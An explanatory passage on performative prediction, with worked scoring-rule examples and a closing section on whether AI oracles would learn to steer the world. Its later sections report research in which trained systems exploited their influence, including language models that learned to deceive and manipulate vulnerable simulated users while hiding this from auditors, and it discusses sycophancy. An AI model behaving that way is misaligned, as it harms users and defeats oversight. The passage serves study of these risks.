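The obvious alternative is to aim for the lowest performative risk. But Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that a new model θ can achieve a low performative risk in two ways. If φ is the model currently in use, and Risk(θ, D) means the average loss of θ on data D, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the new model's loss on today's data, which a company can lower by learning to predict better. The part in brackets is the change in loss caused by the new model's effect on the data, and lowering that part is steering.

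The stable forecast and the optimal forecast can differ. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give an example in which a forecast affects the bias of a coin. In one version, announcing a chance p of heads makes the actual chance 0.6 + 0.2p. The stable forecast is 75%, which matches the actual chance it produces, but the optimal forecast is 83.3%.

| | Announce 75% | Announce 83.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Actual chance of heads | 75% | 76.7% |
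| Loss on the data from the 75% forecast | 0.1875 | 0.1944 |
| Change in loss from the new data | 0 | −0.0111 |
| Performative risk | 0.1875 | 0.1833 |

The optimal forecast, 83.3%, overstates the chance of heads by nearly seven points. It does worse on the old data, but it makes heads more common, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. This lowers the loss slightly more than the exaggeration raises it. A company that tries out many forecasts and keeps the one with the lowest loss in use will arrive at 83.3% even if nobody intends to exaggerate.

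A video platform has more ways to do this. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner suggest in *Performative Power* (2022) that it could reward creators for making similar videos, whose popularity is easier to predict. It could also recommend addictive videos, because viewers who can't stop watching are predictable and profitable. Performative risk doesn't penalize either strategy, since it measures only how well the predictions fit the resulting data. By the same measure, the restaurant critic does equally well whether every restaurant survives or every one closes.

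How much a company can gain from steering depends on how far it can change people's behaviour. Hardt and colleagues call this its *performative power*:

P = the largest value, over all actions f open to the company, of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here f stands for an action, not the response function, z(u) is a person's current data, z_f(u) is what the data would be if the company took action f, and "dist" is the distance between them. Suppose three viewers watch 10, 20 and 30 minutes of political videos a day. Under one new ranking they would watch 15, 20 and 40 minutes, an average change of 5 minutes. Under another they would watch 0, 10 and 30 minutes, an average change of about 6.7. If these are the company's only options, its performative power is the larger average, about 6.7 minutes.

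Hardt and colleagues proved that the most a company can gain by steering, compared with ordinary training on existing data, is proportional to its performative power. A company with no performative power can only learn from the data. They compare such a company to a small seller who must accept the market price, and one with high performative power to a seller large enough to set it.

In a simple economic model, a monopoly has the most performative power, because users will tolerate a lot of inconvenience before giving up the service. Personalised predictions increase this power, and alternatives to the service reduce it. Two companies with perfectly interchangeable services have none, because users can switch instead of adapting. Few real services are perfectly interchangeable, so competition will usually reduce companies' power to steer users without eliminating it.

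An investigator can estimate performative power without knowing what a company is trying to achieve. If an experiment finds that moving a video to the top of the page makes people watch it more, the platform's power is at least as large as that effect. This makes the measure useful to competition regulators, although it doesn't show whether a company has used its power.

### Choosing the goal separately

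If a model can lower its loss by steering outcomes, someone has to decide which outcomes are worth steering towards. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, point out that choosing a loss already involves this decision. Squared error rewards only accuracy, whereas the loss 1 − y, where y = 1 means that a pupil graduates, rewards only graduation. Normally, a developer must choose one loss before training and train a new model to pursue a different goal.

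Kim and Perdomo propose learning what each decision would lead to before choosing the goal. Suppose a school can report that a pupil has either a 60% or a 90% chance of graduating. If it reports 60%, the pupil gets tutoring and the actual chance is 85%. If it reports 90%, the pupil gets no tutoring and the actual chance is 80%.

| | Report 60% | Report 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Actual chance of graduating | 85% | 80% |
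| Expected squared error | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Expected value of 1 − y | 0.15 | 0.20 |

A school that wants accurate reports should choose 90%, and one that wants pupils to graduate should choose 60%. Either school can work out its choice from the same two facts about the pupil's chances. Kim and Perdomo call a model that gives near-optimal decisions for every goal in a collection a *performative omnipredictor*. They proved that a fairly simple one exists whenever the goals and the decision rules it is compared with are simple, even if the true effects of the decisions are extremely complicated.

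This doesn't prevent steering, since a lender could use the same model to choose decisions that make borrowers default. But it makes the goal an explicit choice that other people can question.

The method requires that decisions change only a person's outcome and that a decision about one person not affect anyone else. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a school with limited staff breaks the second condition, because tutoring one pupil may leave less time for another. The training data must also come from decisions made at random, so a school would have to choose which pupils to tutor by lottery.

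### How little is known about real responses

Any method for finding an optimal model needs information about how people respond. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe one that uses each trial efficiently. After a bank has used one model, it can calculate how any other model would have done on the same data. If it also knows a limit on how strongly people respond, it can calculate a range for the other model's performative risk, and may be able to reject that model without using it. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe another approach, in which the bank tries several models, fits an approximate distribution map to the results and finds the best model for that map. This approach needs less data but can pick the wrong model if the real map has a different shape.

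Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has collected a distribution map from the real world. To collect one, researchers would have to put many models into use and wait for people to adjust to each, which would be slow, expensive and sometimes unethical. Most experiments, like the credit simulation, combine real records with an invented response. The few studies with real responses concern predictions that change only outcomes, which are easier to study. The Wisconsin dropout study tested whether predictions changed outcomes and couldn't rule out that they had no effect. The convergence theorems are mathematically sound, but nobody knows how often real populations meet their conditions.

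*When Prediction Shapes the Future* (Xie, Zhang and Cheung, 2026) gives the example of a shop whose software predicts that an item will run out. The shop restocks early, so sales stay level, and a model retrained on the sales figures may learn that there was never a risk. Xie and colleagues expect the problem to grow as AI agents store the results of their own actions and reuse them as evidence about the world. They recommend storing each forecast with the model version, the rule for acting on the forecast and the action that followed.

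Such a log still wouldn't show what sales would have been without the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that if a fixed formula turns each person's features into a forecast, analysts often can't separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the features, because people with the same features always get the same forecast. Adding randomness to the forecasts can solve this, but then some people receive a forecast that their data don't support.

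## Why accuracy scores can reward steering

In the coin example, the forecaster lowered the loss by exaggerating, because the exaggerated forecast made the coin more predictable. Proper scoring rules are sure to reward honesty only if the forecast can't change the event. Oesterheld and colleagues found that when it can, a forecaster who wants the highest score will usually report something false. Even a forecaster limited to true forecasts can have a reason to prefer one over another, because it scores better.

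### Why honesty normally pays

Under the quadratic score, if a forecaster reports p and the actual chance is q, the average score is

q² + (1 − q)² − 2(p − q)²

The first two terms measure how predictable the event is. They add up to 1 if the event is certain to happen or certain not to, and to 0.5 if it is a coin toss. The last term is a penalty for error. If the forecast can't change q, the forecaster controls only the penalty, which is zero when p = q. In the earlier example of a bank with a 70% chance of a run, reporting 90% lowered the forecaster's expected score by 2 × 0.2² = 0.08.

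This score equals 1 minus twice the average squared error, so raising the score is the same as lowering the loss. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), most recent work reverses the sign of scoring rules, so that lower scores are better.

The general proof uses a result from *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005). The result describes a graph with the actual chance along the bottom and the average score for an honest report up the side. If a scoring rule is strictly proper, meaning that only the honest report gets the best average score, the graph bends upward like a bowl. The average scores of a forecaster who always reports 80% form a straight line that touches the curve at 80%. The line is below the curve everywhere else, so for any other actual chance, reporting 80% earns a lower average score than an honest report.

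The proof compares two reports at the same actual chance, so it doesn't show which report is best when the report itself changes the chance. A false report still scores below the curve, but it may change the chance to one where the curve is much higher. The proof therefore needs an assumption that John McCarthy stated in a 1956 paper on scoring forecasts, that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij observe in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) that most work on scoring rules still makes this assumption.

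### When a false forecast scores best

Suppose an influential analyst forecasts whether a new film will make a profit, and a higher forecast brings in larger audiences. The response function is a straight line:

f(p) = p* + α(p − p*)

Here p* is the only fixed point, and α is the strength of the analyst's influence. Suppose p* is 60% and α is 0.4. Adding ten points to the forecast then adds four points to the actual chance.

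| Announced chance | Actual chance | Predictability | Penalty for error | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 | 0 | 0.520 |
| 70% | 64% | 0.539 | 0.007 | 0.532 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.565 | 0.029 | 0.536 |
| 90% | 72% | 0.597 | 0.065 | 0.532 |
| 100% | 76% | 0.635 | 0.115 | 0.520 |

The analyst gets the highest expected score by announcing an 80% chance of profit, which makes the actual chance 68%. That forecast scores 1.6 − 0.68 = 0.92 if the film makes a profit and 0.4 − 0.68 = −0.28 if it doesn't, so its expected score is 0.68 × 0.92 − 0.32 × 0.28 = 0.536. The honest forecast has an expected score of 0.520, and so does announcing that the film is certain to make a profit.

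To find the best report in general, write q for f(p) and raise the report very slightly. Predictability then rises at a rate of α(4q − 2), and the penalty rises at a rate of 4(1 − α)(p − q). At the best report the two rates are equal, which simplifies to

p − f(p) = α(p − ½)

The left side is the error in the forecast. For the film, it is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, or 12 points. Solving for p gives the best report directly:

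p = [(1 − α)p* − α/2] / (1 − 2α)

This gives (0.36 − 0.2) / 0.2 = 0.8, or 80%, for the film, and 83.3% for the coin in the previous section. The error disappears only if the forecast has no influence or the best report is 50%, where a small change in the actual chance barely affects predictability.

A self-defeating forecast has a negative α. If α = −0.4 and p* is still 60%, the best report is about 57.8%, which makes the actual chance 60.9%. The analyst now understates the film's chances, because a lower forecast makes a profit more likely and the result easier to predict.

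*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a 2022 post by members of the same team, explains the incentive with a betting market. A trader holds 60 contracts that each pay $1 if a candidate wins, and the candidate has a 60% chance of winning. Suppose buying one more contract for 62 cents would raise that chance to 61%. The trader would lose a cent on the new contract, but the 60 contracts already held would each become worth a cent more. Maximising a proper score is mathematically equivalent to trading in such a market. A forecaster who has reported a high probability has in effect already bought many contracts.

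Other proper scoring rules change the size of the exaggeration. The logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models to predict text, is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Under this rule, the analyst's best report is about 73%, which makes the actual chance 65%. A forecaster who announces 100% and is wrong scores minus infinity, so this rule never makes it worthwhile to claim certainty about an uncertain event.

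### When influence is strong

The formula for the best report stops working when influence is strong. When α is below 0.5, the average score rises to a single peak as the report increases, then falls. Above 0.5, the graph curves upward, so the highest score is at one end. The best report is then 100% if the fixed point is above 50%, and 0% if it is below. For the film, the best report reaches 100% at a slightly lower α, about 0.44.

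| Influence (α) | Best report | Actual chance | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61.3% | 60.1% | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | 67.5% | 62.3% | 5.3 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 68% | 12 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 80% | 20 |
| 0.7 | 100% | 88% | 12 |
| 0.9 | 100% | 96% | 4 |

The error shrinks again at high values of α because the film's chances follow the forecast more closely, which also means the analyst is steering the outcome more. With α = 0.9, the forecast raises the chance of a profit from 60% to 96% and is wrong by only four points. Someone who checked only calibration would therefore worry less in this range as the analyst's influence grew.

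Oesterheld and colleagues use a more extreme case to prove that the best report can be almost as far as possible from the only fixed point. Suppose the actual chance is 2.4% when the forecast is 0%, and rises by 0.97 points for each point in the forecast until it reaches 80%, then stays there. The only correct forecast is 80%, which has a quadratic score of 0.68. Announcing 0% scores 0.952. That forecast is off by 2.4 points, and it almost eliminates an event that would have been likely under the honest forecast. Steering is therefore possible even when an event has only one fixed point and that point is safe.

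### An earlier model with audits

In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) had already studied the straight-line response, calling it "drift". Without an audit, Chan's formula again gives 80% as the best report for the film. Chan also added an audit that might catch an expert who misreports, with an expected penalty that grows with the distance between the report and the original probability. If the penalty is the square of that distance, and the score is minus the squared error, the best report falls to 63.3%. A larger penalty brings it closer to 60%, but under a strictly proper rule, no finite penalty makes honesty exactly optimal unless the original probability is 0%, 50% or 100%.

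Chan's other model, "reversion", covers cases where a forecast that is too confident makes the event less predictable. If a pollster says that a candidate is almost certain to win, some of the candidate's supporters may stay at home. The best report is then closer to 50% than the original probability. Chan counts a report as honest if it matches the probability before the announcement. Under reversion, announcing such a report usually makes it false, so the two papers' standards of honesty differ.

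Chan proposes paying the expert a fixed amount and relying on the audit alone. This removes the reward for steering, but the auditor must be able to detect a departure from the original probability. Chan also acknowledges that it is unclear how to penalize an algorithm for failing an audit.

### Choosing among true forecasts

Even a forecaster who reports only true probabilities may have several to choose from. The bank run in the first section has three fixed points, so the newspaper could truthfully announce a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run. The penalty for error is zero in each case, so the quadratic score depends only on how predictable the outcome is.

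| Announced and actual chance of a run | Average score |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82 |
| 60% | 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 |
| 90% | 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 |

The newspaper gets a better accuracy score by avoiding the uncertain middle forecast. But the score gives it no reason to choose the forecast that probably saves the bank over the one that probably destroys it.

This tie depends on the newspaper telling the truth. If it can announce anything, its best low forecast is about 3%, which makes the actual chance 8.2% and scores 0.844. Announcing that a run is certain makes the actual chance 94.6% and scores 0.892, the highest score available. With this particular response function, a newspaper that cared only about its quadratic score would therefore publish a false forecast that probably destroys the bank, even if it didn't want the bank to fail.

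Like the quadratic score, other strictly proper scoring rules favor extreme fixed points. The 2022 post proves that, under any such rule, either all the fixed points above a given one score better than it does, or all those below it do. If the rule treats the two outcomes symmetrically, the fixed point furthest from 50% scores best.

An asymmetric rule can favour one outcome. Suppose a forecaster who reports p scores 2p − p² if the run happens and −p² if it doesn't. This rule is strictly proper, so an honest report has the highest expected score when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. But an honest report of p scores p² on average, so the three fixed points score 0.01, 0.36 and 0.81. The newspaper therefore does best by publishing the highest of the three forecasts, which will probably destroy the bank. The mirror image of the rule would favour the lowest, which will probably save it.

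Using the mirror image might help if everyone agreed that runs were bad. But it would give the forecaster a goal other than accuracy, and the forecaster could still gain by understating the risk.

### What better scoring rules can and can't do

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids these problems in general. For any such rule and any fixed point strictly between 0% and 100%, there is a response function that has no other fixed point and under which some false report scores higher than the accurate one.

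The proof starts with the restaurant critic, whose forecasts all come true. Some other forecast must therefore score better than the one chosen. The critic's influence is then weakened very slightly, so that only the chosen forecast is still exactly correct. The scores barely change, so the other forecast still scores better, although it is now slightly false.

A second theorem shows that such cases are typical. If someone picks a smooth response function at random, from a distribution that doesn't favour any exact value or slope, the best report has zero probability of being a fixed point strictly between 0% and 100%. For two outcomes, the best report could be such a fixed point only if the response function were exactly flat there or the report were at the lowest point of the curve of honest scores. Both are possible, but they have probability zero. The theorem doesn't apply to a forecast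 of a comet's return, because its response function is flat everywhere.

The error has a limit that depends on how much the forecast influences the outcome. With two outcomes, let L be the most that the actual chance can move for each point of change in the forecast. The error in the best report is at most L/2 under the quadratic score and about 0.22 × L under the logarithmic score. For the film, these limits are 20 points and about 9 points. Under either score, a forecaster with little influence will therefore be nearly honest, though the logarithmic score sets the tighter limit.

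For two outcomes, a suitable scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. The paper uses rules under which an honest report of p scores an average of e^(Kp)/K, where e is about 2.718 and the designer chooses K. The error is then at most L/K. To keep the analyst's error within one percentage point, K must be at least 40. When K is 40, the best report is 61.7%, which makes the actual chance 60.7%.

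The drawback is that the penalty for an error now varies enormously with the actual probability. With K = 40, the penalty for a one-point error is about 900 times as large when the actual chance is 67% as when it is 50%, and about 79 trillion times as large at 90% as at 10%. Nobody could pay a human forecaster this way, and an AI trained on such scores might learn to predict well only where errors are heavily penalized. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has similarly uneven penalties, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

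These rules also let the forecaster choose among true forecasts. The average score for an honest forecast rises with p, so the newspaper would score best with a forecast close to 90%, and the bank would then probably fail.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response function with a given limit on influence. With two outcomes, a forecaster can only raise or lower one probability, but with three it can also shift probability among the outcomes in ways that leave the score for an honest report unchanged. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a response function in which misreporting in one of these directions pushes the actual probabilities towards a higher score.

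The theorem rules out perfection, but it doesn't show that large errors are unavoidable. When influence is weak, the proof establishes a minimum error of only about 1.3% of L. The true minimum could be higher, but the proof doesn't exclude rules that do much better than the quadratic score.

Boeken and colleagues prove a related impossibility result for conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if someone takes a particular action. They also propose scoring forecasters only on their error, leaving out predictability. This requires several outcomes under the same forecast. Suppose the analyst announces 80% for each of 100 similar films and 68 make a profit. The squared gap is 0.12² = 0.0144. Chance accounts for part of any such gap, so they subtract 0.68 × 0.32 / 99, or about 0.0022, leaving an estimated error of 0.0122.

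An analyst judged on this number has no reason to exaggerate. Every fixed point has an expected error of zero, so the analyst also has no reason to prefer a more predictable one. But the method can't score a forecast of a single event, such as one bank's failure, and it doesn't reward the analyst for choosing the fixed point that is best for the people affected.

### How large the errors are in simulations

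Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasters who maximise the quadratic score to see how large their errors might be. For two outcomes, they used the same straight-line response as in the film example and varied the fixed point and the influence. For α up to 0.5, the largest errors they found reached the theoretical limit. An analyst with α = 0.25, for example, can be wrong by up to 12.5 points.

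They also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes, using 1,000 randomly generated linear response functions. They stopped 52 runs that hadn't finished within two minutes, leaving 948. The average error, measured as the straight-line distance between the reported and actual probabilities, was 0.100. Overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven gives an error of about this size. The middle half of the errors fell between 0.042 and 0.138.

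On average, the best report was 0.152 away from the fixed point, so the forecasts were further from the honest answer than their errors alone would suggest. Errors tended to be larger when the forecaster had more influence (a correlation of 0.31) and, more strongly, when the fixed point was further from giving all five outcomes equal probability (0.41). This fits the two-outcome formula, in which the error depends on both influence and the report's distance from 50%.

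The simulations contain no real forecasters or audiences, and the average of 0.100 depends on how the researchers generated the response functions. A different method could have given a much larger or smaller average, so 0.100 isn't an estimate of how inaccurate a published forecast will be.

### How far the simple model applies

The model assumes that the forecaster knows how people will respond to each report and chooses the report with the highest expected score. The forecaster doesn't need to know the response exactly, because it can average over the possible responses. But it still has to find the higher-scoring report, and finding it may improve the score only slightly.

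For the straight-line response with α below 0.5, as long as the best report is between 0% and 100%, the gain over honesty is

2α²(p* − ½)² / (1 − 2α)

Reducing the analyst's influence from 0.4 to 0.05 shrinks the advantage nearly 300-fold, from 0.016 to about 0.00006. Because scores also vary by chance, an analyst who tried both reports would need more than ten million forecasts to notice such a small advantage. An analyst who understood how audiences respond could calculate the advantage without any trials. The model therefore gives more reason to worry about a forecaster that can reason about its own influence, or that has a lot of it, than about one that learns by trial and error and barely affects events.

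Real responses to forecasts are often not smooth. In the heart attack example, no forecast is correct, because any figure above 20% leads to treatment, which makes the risk 15%, and any other figure leaves the risk at 40%. The theorem about smooth functions doesn't apply, but the forecaster still has a reason to steer. Announcing just over 20% gets the patients treated and scores about 0.74, while the best forecast that leaves them untreated scores 0.44. Steering helps the patients here because heart attacks are easier to predict when the risk is 15% than when it is 40%.

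A forecaster also might not try to maximise its score in this way. Oesterheld and colleagues show that some common training methods adjust each forecast to fit the outcomes without rewarding its effect on them, and so tend towards fixed points. But the model covers only one forecast at a time. The 2022 post suggests that an AI's influence could build up over many forecasts, even if each one has little effect.

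## The argument that an AI oracle would steer the world

When a forecast can affect the outcome, a forecaster rewarded for accuracy can gain by announcing a false probability. If several probabilities would each prove true once announced, the forecaster can also gain by choosing the one that makes events easiest to predict. Some AI safety researchers worry that a very capable AI could come to do this on a large scale, even if its developers built it only to answer questions.

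An *AI oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions or makes forecasts. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the idea as a safety measure in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They saw no strong reason to think that AI would stop at human-level intelligence, and a system far beyond that level could direct the future according to goals that might be flawed. Giving such a system the right goals had turned out to be harder than expected. They warned that even an oracle would be hard to control, although it looks like an easier problem because it can't spend money or operate machines, and people can think about its answers before acting on them.

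Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that early work mostly tried to contain a superintelligence that might already have its own aims. The argument in this section is about an oracle that starts with no aims and learns to steer the world from its training.

### Two thought experiments

Armstrong's post on self-confirming predictions, *Predicting perverse donors*, imagines a donor who has written a charity a cheque for £1,000,000. Before handing it over, the donor asks the charity to predict the amount, then tears up the cheque and writes a new one for £1 less than the prediction. If the charity predicts £700,000, it gets £699,999. The only accurate prediction is £0, because the donor can't give less than nothing. If the donor adds £1 instead, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000, the most the donor is willing to give.

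The donor's reaction is tiny, but it moves the accurate prediction as far as possible from the £1,000,000 that the charity would have received if nobody had asked. The size of the original cheque makes no difference. Counting any prediction within £1 as accurate doesn't help either, because every prediction from £0 to £2,000,000 would then qualify.

Armstrong admits few donors behave like this. In a more plausible example, the owner of a company that makes $100,000 a year asks a highly capable AI to predict next year's profit, and the AI answers zero. The owner assumes the AI has foreseen a disaster and closes the company, which then makes nothing. If the AI had answered $10 million, the owner might have looked for the one risky project that could earn that much and put all the company's money into it. Either answer could turn out to be right. The AI could give either one without any ill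 will towards the company, just by searching for a figure that will be true once the owner has heard it.

His strangest example is a forecast of £192,116,518,914.20. Its digits spell SUPERINT if 1 stands for A, 2 for B and so on. The owner reads this as a hint and builds a superintelligence, which earns exactly that sum.

Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a machine that learns to predict anything by reducing its errors. Demski asks whether such a machine would end up manipulating people, since a self-fulfilling prophecy never counts as an error. The story started a long debate among AI safety researchers about what kind of learning would lead to manipulation.

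The argument that it would happen has four premises:

1. The oracle's answers affect the events they are about.
2. The oracle can represent that effect.
3. Its training, or its developers' choice between versions of it, favours answers whose effects improve its score.
4. What the oracle learns in this way carries over when many people use it.

An oracle could also do damage without the learning described in the last two premises. If it were asked about the bank in the first section, it might announce a 90% chance of a run just because that was the first correct forecast it found. The four premises are an argument for a worse outcome, in which the system tends to choose its answers for their effects.

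### Whether the answers change anything

Forecasts can change events, as they do when doctors withdraw life support because of a prognosis, but they don't always. Wisconsin's dropout labels may have made no difference, and giving an answer about a comet's orbit or a mathematical proof will not make the answer true.

Armstrong raises a further doubt about his own examples. Self-fulfilling forecasts tend to concern events that were already finely balanced, such as close elections, where a small influence is enough to change the result. The predicted outcome could therefore easily have happened without the forecast. Donors can't give money they don't have, and most have settled on an amount before anyone makes a prediction.

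He replies that a forecast can also reveal an option people hadn't considered, as the $10 million forecast does. Their behaviour then changes a lot, and nothing keeps the outcome close to what it would have been without the forecast.

Ignoring an oracle to make it harmless would defeat its purpose. People would build one to help them decide which drug to develop or which bank to rescue, so they will most want to ask questions whose answers could change what they do. The first premise therefore holds for much of an oracle's useful work, though some answers will have much larger effects than others.

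### Whether the oracle can represent its own effect

Demski's machine might never connect its answers with what happens next. John_Maxwell (2019) argued in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* that this would be the normal case. The machine's model of the world might include an object called the Predict-O-Matic, which sits on a desk and makes accurate forecasts, but the machine would have no special awareness of being that object. Predicting its own next answer in detail would also be difficult, because it would have to simulate itself, and the simulated machine would have to simulate itself too, without end.

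One reply is that machine learning tends to find efficient solutions. A system that needs both to make predictions and to model how it makes them would avoid a lot of duplication by using the same machinery for both. It would then have something like a sense of self. But this applies only if the training data contain enough about the system for it to need a model of itself.

A better reply is that a rough model is enough. An economist doesn't have to simulate a central banker's brain to know that markets react to central bank announcements. John_Maxwell later accepted a version of this in a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, which considers a machine that knows itself only from the outside. Suppose it has noticed that the box on the desk is nearly always right, but doesn't know that it is the box. If it expects the box to forecast a bank failure, it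 will also expect the bank to fail, and so it will make that self-fulfilling forecast itself.

Current language models probably meet this premise to some degree. Their training text covers bank runs and self-fulfilling prophecies, and developers' instructions routinely describe them as AI assistants. From this, a model can infer that readers may act on its answer.

Predicting an answer's effects is different from choosing the answer because of them, however. Bengio and colleagues argue that an honest predictor could forecast the consequences of its own answers just as it forecasts anything else. An oracle given the bank's whole response function could calculate that 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct, but that calculation would not make it favor any of them. A preference would have to come from somewhere else, most likely training.

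### Whether training rewards the effect

The argument mainly depends on this premise, and whether it is true depends on the kind of training.

Suppose developers train a forecaster on old questions. They give it a question from 2023 without the answer, and it produces a probability. They then compare the probability with what happened and adjust the model's parameters slightly to reduce the error. The model's output can't change what happened in 2023. In the film example, announcing an 80% chance of profit instead of an honest 60% scored better because the announcement brought in audiences. For old films, the same exaggeration can't bring in audiences, and it worsens the score by an average of 0.08 points per film.

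Training on an archive could still accidentally produce a system that steers the world, since many internal mechanisms would give the same answers to old questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is very unlikely, because serious harm would require coordinated errors across many answers, and the training does not reward such errors.

Live data make a difference only if the training method rewards answers for their consequences. A developer might instead publish a forecast, wait for the outcome and then adjust the model towards it, just as with an old question, without accounting for the forecast's role in causing that outcome. Such training tends towards fixed points, and Oesterheld and colleagues show that prediction markets do too.

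Something that looks like steering can still develop gradually. Suppose a man asks an assistant every morning what he will do that evening, and often takes the answer as a suggestion. If it predicts a run, he is a little more likely to go running, and the next training update makes the assistant more confident that he runs. His evenings become increasingly regular, although training never rewarded the assistant for making them so.

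In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the system tries various answers, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that a high reward followed. This happens whether an answer earned its reward by being well informed or by changing the outcome. When forecasts are scored on live results, the film analyst's false forecast scores better than the honest one, so reinforcement learning would favour it. Developers produce the same effect if they deploy several models and keep whichever scores best.

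### Experiments with very small learners

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built two simple tests to find which learning methods pick up such a reward. In one, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each averaging zero, so its best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other will be exactly zero in the next round and so easy to predict. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, a prediction just above 0.5 raises the average squared error by about 0.25 in this round and lowers it by 1 in the next. A learner passes the test if it ignores this opportunity.

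Learners trained in the ordinary way, by adjusting their parameters after each error, passed. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth, varying the copies' settings. With large populations, the learners often failed. A learner that happened to predict above 0.5 scored better later, so the method copied it.

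The other test is a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always scores half a point more in the current round, but cooperating adds a whole point to the next one. Krueger and colleagues gave the learners the objective of maximizing only the current round's score, so they should always have defected. Ordinary learners did, but population-based training again often produced cooperation.

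Q-learning, a common method that keeps a running estimate of the reward for each move, failed even without any selection between learners. In three of five runs, it went on cooperating 80–90% of the time. Learners tend to repeat their moves, so most of the data on each move came from rounds that followed the same move. This made cooperating and defecting look about equally good. Q-learning has no model of the world, so a system can learn to exploit its influence on the future without being able to represent that influence.

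Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site that recommends articles. They designed it so that showing users a topic increased their interest in it, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to come back. They ran it 20 times with population-based training and 20 times without. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests more and drove some types of user away faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type was left. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, which suggests that a recommender must be fairly accurate before it can benefit from its influence.

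The researchers largely prevented the problem in the two simple tests by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's influence benefited another. This didn't work on the simulated news site.

The researchers tested tiny systems in worlds designed to reward steering, so the results can't show how likely steering is in practice. They do show that two systems with the same goal and the same data can behave differently because they learn in different ways. A developer who starts choosing between models by how they perform in live use, perhaps to save time, may introduce a reward for steering without changing the definition of a good forecast.

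However, selecting the best of 16 models conveys at most four bits of information, far too little to build an elaborate strategy from nothing. Selection can only favour a tendency that some of the models already have.

### Language models rewarded by their users

Developers have already trained language models on people's opinions of the models' answers, which the answers themselves can change. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare or rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Bengio and colleagues point out that this explicitly rewards a model for its effect on the person judging it. They link it to sycophancy, chat models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which can be dangerous if a vulnerable user has a delusion or a reckless plan.

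Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested a stronger version of this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They used reinforcement learning to train language models on ratings from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly towards everyone else, so an auditor reading a random sample of conversations could easily have missed the manipulation.

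The users were simulated, and real people may be harder or easier to manipulate. The models also had to change only a rating, whereas an oracle would have to change an election or a company's profits. But the mechanism is the same as in the third premise. An answer changes a person, the person's reaction becomes the reward, and training strengthens whatever produced it.

### Language models that forecast

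Since 2025, researchers have also used reinforcement learning to make language models better at forecasting real events. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Benjamin Turtel and colleagues trained a model on questions from a prediction market and related news headlines. It had only 14 billion parameters but forecast at least as accurately as much larger models.

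The rewards came from real outcomes, but that satisfies the third premise only if the model answered before the questions were resolved. If researchers collect questions that already have answers, hide the answers and then train the model, its forecasts come too late to affect the outcomes. This is still archive training, even though it uses reinforcement learning. The main risk is that the model has already seen the answers, which would make it look more skilful than it is but wouldn't teach it to steer.

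Training on open questions could reward forecasts for causing their own accuracy if people could act on them before the outcomes were known and those outcomes then determined the reward. A developer could remove this problem by keeping the forecasts secret until the questions were resolved, at least for events the developer had no part in.

Even with published forecasts, the reward for steering could be hard to detect because scores vary so much from film to film. Even if the models had as much influence as the film analyst, a developer comparing an honest model with an exaggerating one would need about 5,500 forecasts from each before the difference in scores was twice its standard error. Few forecasters have that much influence over thousands of separate events. A system that predicts what users will click on may have it, because it gets results within seconds and can affect each one.

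A model can also pass on another AI's attempts to steer people, even if its own training never rewarded steering. Evan Hubinger and colleagues discuss this in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which is about using language models purely as predictors of text. Suppose someone asks such a model to predict a brilliant research paper from ten years in the future. By then the most likely author might be an AI, possibly one with harmful aims. An accurate prediction would include whatever that AI would write to influence its readers. The author might even be a copy of the predicting model, in which case the right answer depends on what the model itself tends to write.

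Accuracy is enough to cause this problem, so training on a fixed archive doesn't rule it out. Hubinger and colleagues suggest wording each request so that the predicted text is more likely to have a human author, for example by describing circumstances in which nobody has built a very powerful AI. This becomes harder as AI systems write more of the text that models learn from.

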